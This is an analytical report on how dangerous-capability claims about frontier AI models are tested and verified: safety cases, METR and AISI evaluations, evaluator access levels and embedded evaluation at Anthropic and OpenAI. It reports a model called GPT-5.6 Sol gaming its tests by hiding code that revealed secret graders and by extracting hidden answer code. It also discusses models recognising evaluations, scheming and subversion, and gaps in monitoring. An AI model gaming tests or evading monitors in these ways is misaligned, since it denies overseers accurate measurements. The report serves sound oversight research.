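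Warnings of this kind can fail. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the simplest failure, in which the dangerous ability can appear after its precursor but before the next test. The two abilities may also arrive together because they have a common cause, or a technical breakthrough may let a model skip the expected sequence. AISI's figures suggest that the timing problem is real. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. A developer that had scheduled its tests using the November estimate would have tested too rarely.

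### Assumptions behind a clean result

A developer usually hopes that its model will fail a dangerous-capability test. Barnett and Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic risks from AI, ask what must be true before such a failure justifies confidence in the model. For existing models they name three assumptions:

1. The evaluators have considered every relevant way in which the model could cause harm.
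2. The proxy tasks are valid, so that a model which fails them can't do the dangerous thing.
3. The evaluators have drawn out the model's abilities adequately.

The network claim could fail on any of them. An attacker might use the model to write fraudulent emails without touching the network directly. The model might be able to steal the company's customer records without completing all 32 steps. Or the tester's software might be poor. In their second paper, Barnett and Thiergart note that GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5 percent of one class of software weakness in a public test. With new scaffolding from the Naptime project, the same model exploited 71 percent on a single attempt and 100 percent when it could retry.

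Forecasts about future models need seven assumptions. Three are versions of the assumptions above, applied to future threats and to precursors. The other four are that the precursors are necessary for the dangerous ability, that the gap between the precursors and that ability is large enough for a test to fall inside it, that evaluators track everything that makes models more capable, including better data and algorithms as well as more computing power, and that their forecasts are accurate. Barnett and Thiergart think the assumptions about necessity and the size of the gap can't be rigorously justified at present.

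They are more hopeful about evaluations for misuse by people than for AI systems that cause harm on their own initiative. For misuse, evaluators need to find only what an attacker could find, and they can give themselves advantages such as a version of the model without safety training. For an autonomous system, they would have to find the model's true limit, and nobody knows how to tell when they have reached it. This is a strong reason to name the actor in a claim. "No amateur can do this with the model" is much easier to establish than "the model cannot do this", and it is often what the developer needs to know. Evaluators lose their advantage if the weights leak, because attackers can then modify the model as freely as they can.

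Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to require developers to publish and justify their assumptions, let outside experts review them, and stop development if the justifications are inadequate. Publishing the assumptions would take little effort and would help anyone judging a claim. Stopping development is a far bigger demand. Barnett and Thiergart think many of the assumptions can't currently be justified well, so their rule, applied strictly, would halt much of the work at the leading companies.

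### The structure of an inability argument

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. Nuclear, rail and aviation companies already write them. An inability argument, the simplest kind for AI, is that the system can't do the harmful thing even without safeguards. A control argument is that the safeguards would stop it from doing so.

Goemans and colleagues break a cyber inability argument into layers:

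- **Main claim:** the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
- **Sub-claims about attacks:** it adds no unacceptable risk from known kinds of attack, and the developer would catch new kinds through monitoring after release.
- **Sub-claims about attackers:** for known attacks, the model doesn't raise a non-expert to apprentice level, and so on for each important combination of attacker, method and target.
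- **Sub-claims about tasks:** the model scores below the apprentice mark on finding and exploiting weaknesses.
- **Evidence:** test results, records of individual runs, and independent reviews.

Each step down the list needs its own supporting claim. Splitting a claim into parts works only if the parts cover the whole claim, and replacing a real attack with a set of puzzles works only if the puzzles are representative. Reviewers should spend most of their time on these supporting claims, because the test scores at the bottom are usually the least controversial part. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge weak points in their own template, such as their assumption, made without evidence, that they have identified all the main reasons a test might understate a model's ability.

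A defeater is a reason to doubt some part of the argument. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) distinguishes three types, illustrated here with the network claim. A rebutting defeater is evidence against the claim itself, such as another tester having watched the model take over the network. An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, such as the command line having crashed in half the runs. An undercutting defeater is a reason the conclusion may not follow even if the evidence is sound, such as the simulated network being much harder to attack than most real ones. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording the reasoning behind each defeater, the assumptions it depends on, and how much it would weaken the argument. This record is most useful when a developer dismisses a defeater, because a reviewer can then check why.

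Google DeepMind has published an inability argument for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model, and outsiders have reviewed the argument. The company argued that the model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. It said the model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, meaning some understanding of its own circumstances. Tests on proxy tasks suggested that the model lacked both abilities, though lacking either one would be enough for the argument.

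*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-month review by six people, who each spent about a day a week on the safety case. They praised its clarity and DeepMind's decision to publish it, but found its main claim underspecified. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers supplied their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident. DeepMind also had not said whether "the model" included scaffolding and memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

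The reviewers also challenged the premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Both events were accidents, and Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own billion-dollar threshold, so neither shows that a scheming AI could do the same. But they show that one change can do enormous damage without any concealment if it gets past ordinary checks, which weakens the claim that stealth is necessary.

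The reviewers judged that DeepMind's tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model did not reliably show these abilities on the company's own tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked them in real use. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which reworks the same case, adds that both inability claims depend on the same method of proxy testing. A flaw in that method could therefore undermine both.

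That paper also notes that many of the defeaters would be fatal to an inability argument on its own but matter less in a case that relies mainly on safeguards. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rest on inability, and that later ones, as models eventually gained dangerous abilities, would argue that those abilities will not lead to unacceptable harm.

### What makes a success valid

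One valid success is enough to show that a capability is present, so evaluators should check each success carefully. A success is not valid if the model already had the answer, either from its training or from something left in the test environment. It is also not valid if the model exploited a fault in the test or used a forbidden method. New, unpublished tasks reduce the risk that the model has already seen the answer.

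Human help is acceptable if the tester discloses it, but reporting an assisted success as the work of the model alone is misleading. Goemans and colleagues distinguish between fully automatic runs, runs in which an evaluator gives hints, and experiments with human users. A success with hints is evidence of what a person and a model can do together, which may matter more than what the model can do alone.

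The environment must resemble the situation in the claim, and someone else should be able to repeat the result. A tester can run the same test a hundred times without noticing a fault in it. For example, the router error in the Zero Energy range, which let models skip the outer machines, would have affected every run. Outsiders can rerun the successful commands from the log on a fresh copy of the network. If the success turns out to be invalid, that run is no longer evidence that the model has the capability, but it doesn't show that the model lacks it.

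### The 32-step attack

The network in the worked example is The Last Ones, a range that AISI built to test whether models can carry out a whole attack. Capture-the-flag tasks test skills separately, whereas a real attacker has to chain dozens of steps across many machines. The Last Ones has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to finish them.

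In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, and the model was still improving near that limit, so AISI expected better results with more tokens.

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the model's success rate, with a standard 95 percent confidence interval of about 7 to 65 percent. For many attackers, the rate matters less than the chance to retry. At a 30 percent success rate per attempt, an attacker with five independent attempts would succeed at least once about 83 percent of the time.

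AISI then received a newer checkpoint of the same model, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. This is weak evidence of improvement, because if the two checkpoints were equally good, the newer one would still outscore the first by at least this much about one time in five. The better evidence comes from Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an attack on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The first checkpoint could not finish it, and the newer one finished it in 3 of 10 attempts.

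The earlier failure on Cooling Tower is a good example of how to report a negative result. AISI found that the model had got stuck in the ordinary office-network part of the range, and warned that the result did not necessarily show weakness at attacking industrial equipment. If a company had claimed, based on that failure, that Mythos Preview couldn't attack industrial systems, its own model's results would have disproved the claim within weeks.

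Success on The Last Ones also leaves much unproved. The model began with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain. The network was small and weakly protected, with no defenders to respond and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, vulnerable business networks from the inside, but could not say for sure whether it could attack well-defended ones. Retrying would also be harder on a real network, where a failed attempt may alert someone. The later successes on Zero Energy partly address the question about well-defended networks, because that range had strong security controls, though it still had no human defenders.

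AISI also has some evidence from outside its ranges. In one project, a model found a five-step route by which an ordinary user of a cloud-computing system could reach other users' work and data. The search cost less than £150 in tokens, and AISI thought a routine review would probably have missed the route. This makes it harder to dismiss the range results as an artefact of simulation, but finding a route is easier than using it against active defenders.

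### When cheating decides the result

Evidence that a capability is present can be ambiguous even when a model succeeds often. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol over a hundred coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

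METR (2026) found that Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In some tasks Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests by which METR would mark its work. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate of its ability then depended on how METR scored these runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
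|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The top of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work because discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

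None of the three methods is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had tried. Counting it as success credits the model with software work it did not do. METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement. It also thinks the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so another tester might get different figures from the same model.

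Which estimate is cautious depends on the claim. Someone who says that Sol can do long software tasks should rely on the lowest estimate, while someone who says that it can't should have to justify rejecting the highest. OpenAI could not use the 11.3-hour estimate to show that Sol falls below a threshold of, say, 100 hours. The cheating is also valid evidence of some skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses, because the model worked out how to extract hidden code from a test environment. It may still show nothing about the model's ability to write the program that METR asked for.

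METR nonetheless concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion may well be correct, but OpenAI controlled part of the evidence for it. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's post. METR reports that the review changed none of its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

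### Tests that run out of difficulty

Even with honest runs, a test can't measure ability beyond its hardest tasks. AISI's set of narrow cyber tasks includes only six that take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and also solved the sixth after AISI lifted its limit of 2.5 million tokens. These scores show that the models can do tasks of about this length, but not whether the models' limit is twenty hours or two hundred. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100 percent on the hacking test ExploitBench, which doesn't reveal an upper limit either.

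AISI keeps the token limit partly because, without it, models succeed so often that the institute can't calculate a time horizon. The limit makes models comparable from one year to the next, but AISI acknowledges that it understates what they can do. The resulting figures are useful for tracking a trend, but they aren't suitable as evidence that a model lacks an ability, since an attacker may be willing to pay for many more tokens.

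The obvious remedy is harder tests, and METR published results from a new set in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The models did worse where the work required judgment. For example, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

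Some critics think that tests overstate what models can do more than they understate it. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that tests favour tasks with clear answers that a machine can mark, and so exaggerate how well models handle messy real work. He cites OpenAI data in which the length of real tasks that its models complete reliably grew much more slowly between June and October than the charts he criticises predicted. His argument is a good reason not to infer from a test score that a model can do a researcher's job, but it is less reassuring about hacking, because a machine can usually check whether a break-in has worked.

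## What visitors, inspectors and embedded evaluators can check

METR's conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol relied partly on scores that OpenAI supplied. Outsiders' access determines how much they have to rely on a company's own figures. Some visitors only watch a demonstration, while some evaluators work in the company's offices for months, read its records and question its staff. Deeper access makes a hidden capability easier to find, but the company running the model can mislead outsiders at every level of access.

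### Guided visits and witnessed tests

On a guided visit, company staff explain how they test a model and perhaps run a demonstration. Visitors who see the model do something dangerous learn that it can, but they learn almost nothing from seeing it fail, because the host chose the model, the task and the day.

A host can mislead visitors without lying by limiting how many runs they see. Claude Mythos Preview took over AISI's 32-step network in 3 of 10 attempts. If a host scheduled a single run of a model with that success rate, visitors would have about a 70 percent chance of seeing it fail. If they insisted on ten runs, they would have only a 3 percent chance of seeing no success.

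Inspectors who watch a developer run its own tests can check more if they have the right to interfere. They can pick tests at random from the developer's full list on the morning of the visit, set the number of attempts, read the commands that start each run, and take away a copy of the logs. They can also ask the developer to run the same test on a second model known to be able to do the task. If that model fails too, something is probably wrong with the test.

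Inspectors can confirm that the developer ran the test it described and got the result it reported, but not that the test was rigorous enough. The developer may have tried several set-ups beforehand and kept the one in which the model did worst, or trained the model to do badly on the tasks in the test. Inspectors should therefore ask for records of earlier runs and bring some tasks of their own.

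### Querying the model

Most outside testers send prompts to a model on the company's servers and read the answers. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) calls this black-box access, because the tester cannot look inside the model.

Testers who get access to a model only after its release have difficulty measuring its capabilities. The public product's refusals hide what the model can do, and usage limits may leave too few runs for a reliable estimate. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that it and Anthropic had each run their own safety tests on the other's publicly released models that summer. Competitors did not usually check each other's work, but the results came too late to affect the release of those models.

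Before release, a company can also give testers the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. This can help them distinguish a refusal or a half-hearted attempt from a real failure, as long as the reasoning reflects what the model is doing. Even so, Charnock and colleagues note that black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding backdoors, hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input.

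The tester sees only the text that comes back. The company's server could pass the prompts to a weaker model, add a hidden instruction, or leave a filter running, and the tester could mistake the resulting failures for a lack of capability.

### Removing safeguards and training the model further

To test whether a model lacks a capability, evaluators need a version that doesn't refuse. The company can switch off the filters on the model's inputs and outputs, and can supply a "helpful-only" version that never had safety training. It could mislead evaluators by building that version from an older checkpoint, so evaluators should ask how the version was made and compare its scores on harmless tasks with the main model's.

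Fine-tuning, or further training on examples that the evaluators choose, is a stronger check. A model that still fails after being trained on similar tasks probably lacks the ability, at least at that level of effort. Fine-tuning also matters if the weights might leak, because anyone who obtained them could train the model too. But evaluators who fine-tune through the company's interface have to trust the company to run all the training they request.

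Some companies also let evaluators see log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each piece of text. Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. A tester who asked a hundred times would have about a 1 percent chance of seeing it, but one with log-probabilities could calculate the answer's probability directly. The tester has to know the answer in advance, so this method is much less useful for a long network attack, which can succeed in too many ways to list.

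### Weights and internal signals

White-box access lets evaluators study a model's activations (the numbers it computes as it runs) and gradients (which show how changing the weights would change the output). Evaluators can also alter the activations during a run or design their own training methods. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which such techniques uncovered dangerous capabilities that tests of inputs and outputs had missed.

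Apollo Research, a company that studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argued in May 2026 that this access is necessary because models can recognize when they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. That is a good reason to look inside a model, but nobody can yet read a complete list of its abilities from its weights. An evaluator who looks inside and finds no sign of a capability still hasn't shown that it is absent, though the search was probably better than one without this access (see "Evidence of absence from training data, weights and computing power").

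Evaluators can work on the company's premises or send instructions through a controlled interface, without taking the weights away. Both options reduce the risk of theft, but the company still controls the machines.

### Three levels of access

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access and mentions several standards without spelling out what each requires. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels that they believe match the code's wording:

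| Level | Access to the model | Information | Suggested use | Wording in the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries and answers, possibly with safeguards off | Minimal, such as the model's standing instructions and a list of safeguards | A minor update or a low-risk model | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Also fine-tuning, log-probabilities and some internal signals | Substantial, such as the share of hazardous material in the training data and the methods behind internal tests | A significant jump in capability | "The state of the art" |
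| AL3 | Also full activations, gradients and custom training methods | Comprehensive, such as full internal reports and test transcripts | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the result | "More innovative" |

By the last of these criteria, a company that wants to release a model without safeguards because the model failed a test should offer AL3. Companies have rarely offered anything close to that. Under the code, evaluators should usually have at least 20 business days, but those who tested Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. With so little time, evaluators can run the tests they already have, but usually can't build new ones or repeat those that broke.

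Even a small amount of information can help. OpenAI once gave METR an attestation, a formal statement that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. METR could not check this, so the attestation was closer to confidence-building than to verification. Still, OpenAI had made a formal claim that a leak or later inspection could expose if it were false.

### Staying inside the company

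Embedded evaluators can follow a model through training, compare its checkpoints and read the records of tests that the company never published. This is especially useful for checking claims that a model can't do something. If a developer tried five set-ups and reported only the one in which its model scored worst, an evaluator with the full records could find the other four. Staff may also remember an informal experiment in which the model did what the official test suggests it can't.

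In September 2026 Apollo Research argued that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. That attack involved misbehaviour as well as ability, but a dangerous ability can also cause harm inside a company before outsiders can test the model.

On-site access to staff and records doesn't replace testing the model, because staff can't report an ability that nobody has noticed, and records can be incomplete. A company could also mislead embedded evaluators by choosing whom they meet, discussing sensitive matters in channels they can't read, or moving a project outside the agreed scope. Evaluators may also grow reluctant to upset people they see every day.

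### Is the tested model the one in use?

A test result is useful only if it comes from the right model. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, that outside assessors had received both early checkpoints and "final launch candidate" versions of its o3 model (*Indicator Survey Responses 02*, 2025). Testing launch candidates is better than testing only early checkpoints, but a candidate may still differ from the version customers get. Longer testing periods can make this more likely, since, as Charnock and colleagues point out, a model may change so much over 20 business days that the tested version no longer represents the released one.

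Evaluators can start by using a cryptographic hash to check that the deployed model has the same weights as the one they tested. A program reads the file of weights and produces a short string of characters, called the hash. Changing even one weight gives a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. The evaluators record the hash during the test, and somebody calculates it again for the deployed model. The company can publish the hash without revealing the weights.

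A mismatch can have an honest cause, since companies often store weights less precisely to run a model more cheaply, and this changes the fingerprint. Evaluators should then fingerprint and test the compressed version as well. Even if the fingerprints match, the system may have changed, because a fingerprint of the weights doesn't cover the software around them. AISI lists longer inputs, new fine-tuning options and new tools such as web search among the changes that may call for another test.

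A company that calculates the fingerprint itself could use the tested file while running a different one. Secure hardware can help. The chip fingerprints the software and weights it loads, then signs the result with a key that only the chip holds, and an outsider checks the signature. The outsider then has to trust the chip's maker and the chip's resistance to tampering. Large models run across many chips, so the check has to cover all of them.

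A zero-knowledge proof could avoid that reliance on hardware. It proves mathematically that an answer came from the weights with the published fingerprint, and reveals nothing else about them. Generating such a proof takes far more computation than producing the answer. Charnock and colleagues think privacy-preserving tools must become more efficient before companies can use them reliably at scale. They also note that secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer, still need all parties to be online at once.

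Evaluators can already run spot checks by buying access as ordinary customers, repeating prompts from the original test and comparing the answers. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the comparison needs many prompts or, better, log-probabilities. If a company used a different model for 5 percent of requests, 50 random checks would reach that model at least once about 92 percent of the time. They would expose the substitution only if the evaluator could tell the two models apart and the company could not recognise the checks. Customers can't spot-check a model that a company uses only internally, so someone with access inside the company would have to do it.

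All these methods compare one model with another, so they can't show that the company has no third model. The section "Checking for undeclared models and sites" covers that problem.

### Secrets on both sides

Companies have good reasons to limit access. Log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design. An evaluator's notes on how to defeat a safeguard would be useful to criminals, and a dishonest evaluator could plan an attack using a model that doesn't refuse harmful requests. AI companies also worry that outsiders working in their offices could take proprietary information to rivals, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

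Evaluators also have secrets to protect, especially their test questions. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, use the term "mutual privacy" for protecting both sides. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) similarly argue that safeguards for remote evaluations must protect the evaluators as well as the company's data.

Many of the measures needed are ordinary security, familiar from other industries. Charnock and colleagues mention temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements, reading rooms, escorts and logs of everything an evaluator does. Most of these protect the company, but an escort who prevents theft also sees what interests the inspectors, and a log of queries contains the evaluator's secret questions. Where possible, a third party should hold such logs, or the evaluator should encrypt them and open them only if somebody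 alleges misuse.

Secure enclaves could protect both sides by releasing only the result, as in the OpenMined demonstration. The two sides would still have to agree on what the result should include, since an evaluator who sees only a final score can't tell whether the model refused, cheated or crashed.

A simpler option, proposed by Apollo Research, is for an independent third party to review the sensitive material and publish only the conclusion. This may be the most practical arrangement at present. The reviewer can verify the claim, but everyone else has to take their word for it, so the reviewer's independence matters a great deal.

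### The promises of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing that AI companies should improve their models more slowly. His first proposal was to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", according to Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*. The evaluators would check that companies followed their safety practices and kept their commitments, assess the models, and report incidents. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised similar access. The White House Accord later that month was weaker, since its signatories promised only to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as NPR reported.

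"Employee-like" is not a precise term, since some employees can see far more than others. On 18 September more than a hundred researchers and leaders of organisations signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It asks for the following:

1. **Independence.** AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators or have other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on the findings.
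2. **Several evaluators.** Companies should bring in organisations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree.
3. **Openness.** Evaluators should be able to speak freely to the company's board and publish their findings and evidence. The company may ask for redactions only for a limited time and for specific reasons, such as security or trade secrets.
4. **Protection from retaliation.** Evaluators should not lose their funding or face lawsuits because a company dislikes what they found.
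5. **Access.** Evaluators should see what the company's own senior risk assessors see, apart from customers' sensitive data, and should be able to talk to staff one-on-one.

Judged by the five questions set out earlier, these conditions would bring embedded evaluation much closer to verification, because evaluators could choose what to examine and take their own measurements. But the letter doesn't specify what a company must do after a bad finding, so the consequences would still depend on its board, its customers and governments.

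### Anthropic and Accenture

Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator on the day of the letter. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture, will test models and their safeguards, watch models in training and speak directly to employees. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and that many details are unsettled.

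The main objection is that Accenture may not be independent of Anthropic. The two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. That appears to breach the forum's condition against other significant business. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work, though it thinks governments or a shared fund should eventually pay. Direct payment is compatible with the letter unless it depends on the findings, but an evaluator hoping for more work may still hesitate to embarrass its client.

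None of this shows that Accenture would hide a bad result, but if it publishes a favourable report, readers will find it hard to know how far the relationship influenced the report. Non-profit evaluators attract suspicion too. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic was in talks with METR about a role that METR would fund itself. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, is among those who doubt that METR is independent, because it has links to people who work for or invest in Anthropic. METR says that neither AI companies nor their executives fund it. Using several evaluators with different ties would help. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic has said the Accenture deal is not exclusive.

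Under its published terms, the partnership between Anthropic and Accenture is a confidence-building measure. Anthropic has described the access it intends to give, but has not named the claims Accenture will test or said what Accenture may publish over Anthropic's objections. The partnership could become verification if the final terms settle both points well.

### First results from OpenAI

OpenAI had already tried a small version of this. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to the company for three weeks in July and August 2026. The two researchers examined internal code and documents and spoke to some of the technical staff. They had escorts on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises. CNA reported in October that they had found several new vulnerabilities in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents.

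This is good evidence that inside access can expose faults. It also supports the forum's point about publication. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which the company could redact sensitive information. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose anything the company redacted. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. The pilot therefore verified much less for outsiders than for OpenAI, METR and Redwood. A second visit to test the fixes would have improved it with little extra effort.

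### OpenAI's agreements of 16 November

OpenAI then signed agreements with four assessors for a first phase of embedded evaluation. According to the longest public account of the terms, blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI says this phase focuses on alignment (whether models act as their developers intend) and safeguards. So even if every assessment goes well, the phase will provide little direct evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability.

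Apollo Research has the clearest plan. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months to assess four claims about subversion, meaning covert action by a model against its developers' intentions:

- training did not give models an incentive to subvert;
- strong tests do not bring out subversion;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

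Evidence can contradict each of these claims, so the plan is much closer to verification than an invitation to look around would be. One valid record of a model attempting subversion would disprove the third claim, but finding no such record would support it only to the extent that Apollo's search was likely to catch one. Testing the fourth claim would help estimate that likelihood, because Apollo could hide known examples among the records and count how many the monitors find.

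UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* says Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or commercial reasons, though it has promised not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. Outsiders can't easily check that promise, because an embarrassing document may also contain trade secrets.

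OpenAI also selects the employees whom Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee with a serious concern may well stay silent under that rule, even though evaluators looking for what a company has overlooked would want to speak to such people.

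The publication terms are a similar compromise. Apollo will publish two reports with its own conclusions, including what it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what it learned from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so, and readers will at least know that a gap exists.

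The other three agreements differ a good deal:

- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI selected the run, but METR would set its own priorities within it, query checkpoints, and try to bring out failures that the company's tests missed. It is an open search with no stated claim to confirm, so it is better suited to finding problems than to ruling them out. It is still closer to inspection than to a visit, because METR takes its own measurements.
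- **Transluce** will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. It is checking the quality of the tests, which matters for any later claim based on them.
- **Goodfire**, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work, and it is hard to call it verification, although Goodfire will publish some findings.

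Critics were disappointed. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in an NPR report republished by Boise State Public Radio that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Mowshowitz thinks the agreements plausibly satisfy the White House Accord but fall short of Altman's promise. That seems right, since few employees need permission to talk to most of their colleagues.

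### Is access evidence?

A September article from the Brookings Institution is titled *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*. Taken literally, the title is correct, because an evaluator could have a desk, a pass and a copy of the weights for a year and never run a test that could find the capability in question.

Deep access also creates more material than people can read, so evaluators may miss the relevant records even when a company hands over everything. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues point out in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that investigators of the Hugging Face attack used other AI agents to search the records for harmful actions, and acknowledged that this method had its own limits and biases.

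Access determines which tests evaluators can run, and so how likely they are to find a capability that is there. A company's willingness to accept deep inspection can also be weak evidence that it is honest. Suppose, using invented figures, that nine in ten honest companies would accept it but only three in ten dishonest ones would. Acceptance would then triple the odds that a company is honest. Accepting a guided tour would not be evidence of honesty, because a dishonest company would have little reason to refuse one.

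OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives two aims for outside assessments: to provide evidence for safety claims and to foster trust. A visit can serve both, but it risks fostering trust without providing evidence. Readers can guard against this only if the evaluator reports what it did. *Audit Cards* (2025), based on a survey of 28 earlier works, suggests disclosing who the auditor is, the scope and methods of the evaluation, the resources and access the auditor had, how the auditor protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work.

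SecureBio has a particularly useful practice of disclosing how long it had with a model, in what configuration, and how any limits on either probably affected its judgment of the risk. Apollo has promised something similar in its two reports, which should list the questions it couldn't assess. Anyone relying on those reports should read that list before the conclusions and ask whether a model that was subverting its developers could have gone unnoticed in one of the gaps.

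## Testing hard enough for a failure to mean something

Evaluators can have every kind of access to a model and still test it badly. A model may fail a task because it refused, misunderstood the instructions, lacked a tool or ran out of tokens, and the score alone doesn't distinguish these causes from inability. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe what AI models can do, argues that a capability claim that omits the elicitation method is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

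Testers usually begin elicitation with the steps that need the fewest resources and work up to those that need more. They remove the model's refusals, improve the prompts, add tools, allow more attempts and more computing power, and finally train the model on the task. Any of these steps can turn a failure into a success, so a failure is stronger evidence that the capability is absent when testers have tried more of them.

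### Refusals, prompts and tools

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how refusals can distort a score. One test has 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. Astra scored 63 percent, well below OpenAI's expert benchmark of 80 percent. But Astra refused some of the questions or answered them only in part, and when OpenAI counted all of those as correct, the score rose to 90 percent. The two scores are equivalent to 38 right answers, 6 wrong answers, and 16 refusals or partial answers. Without refusals, the score could have been anywhere between 63 and 90 percent, so the test didn't show that Astra lacked expert-level knowledge.

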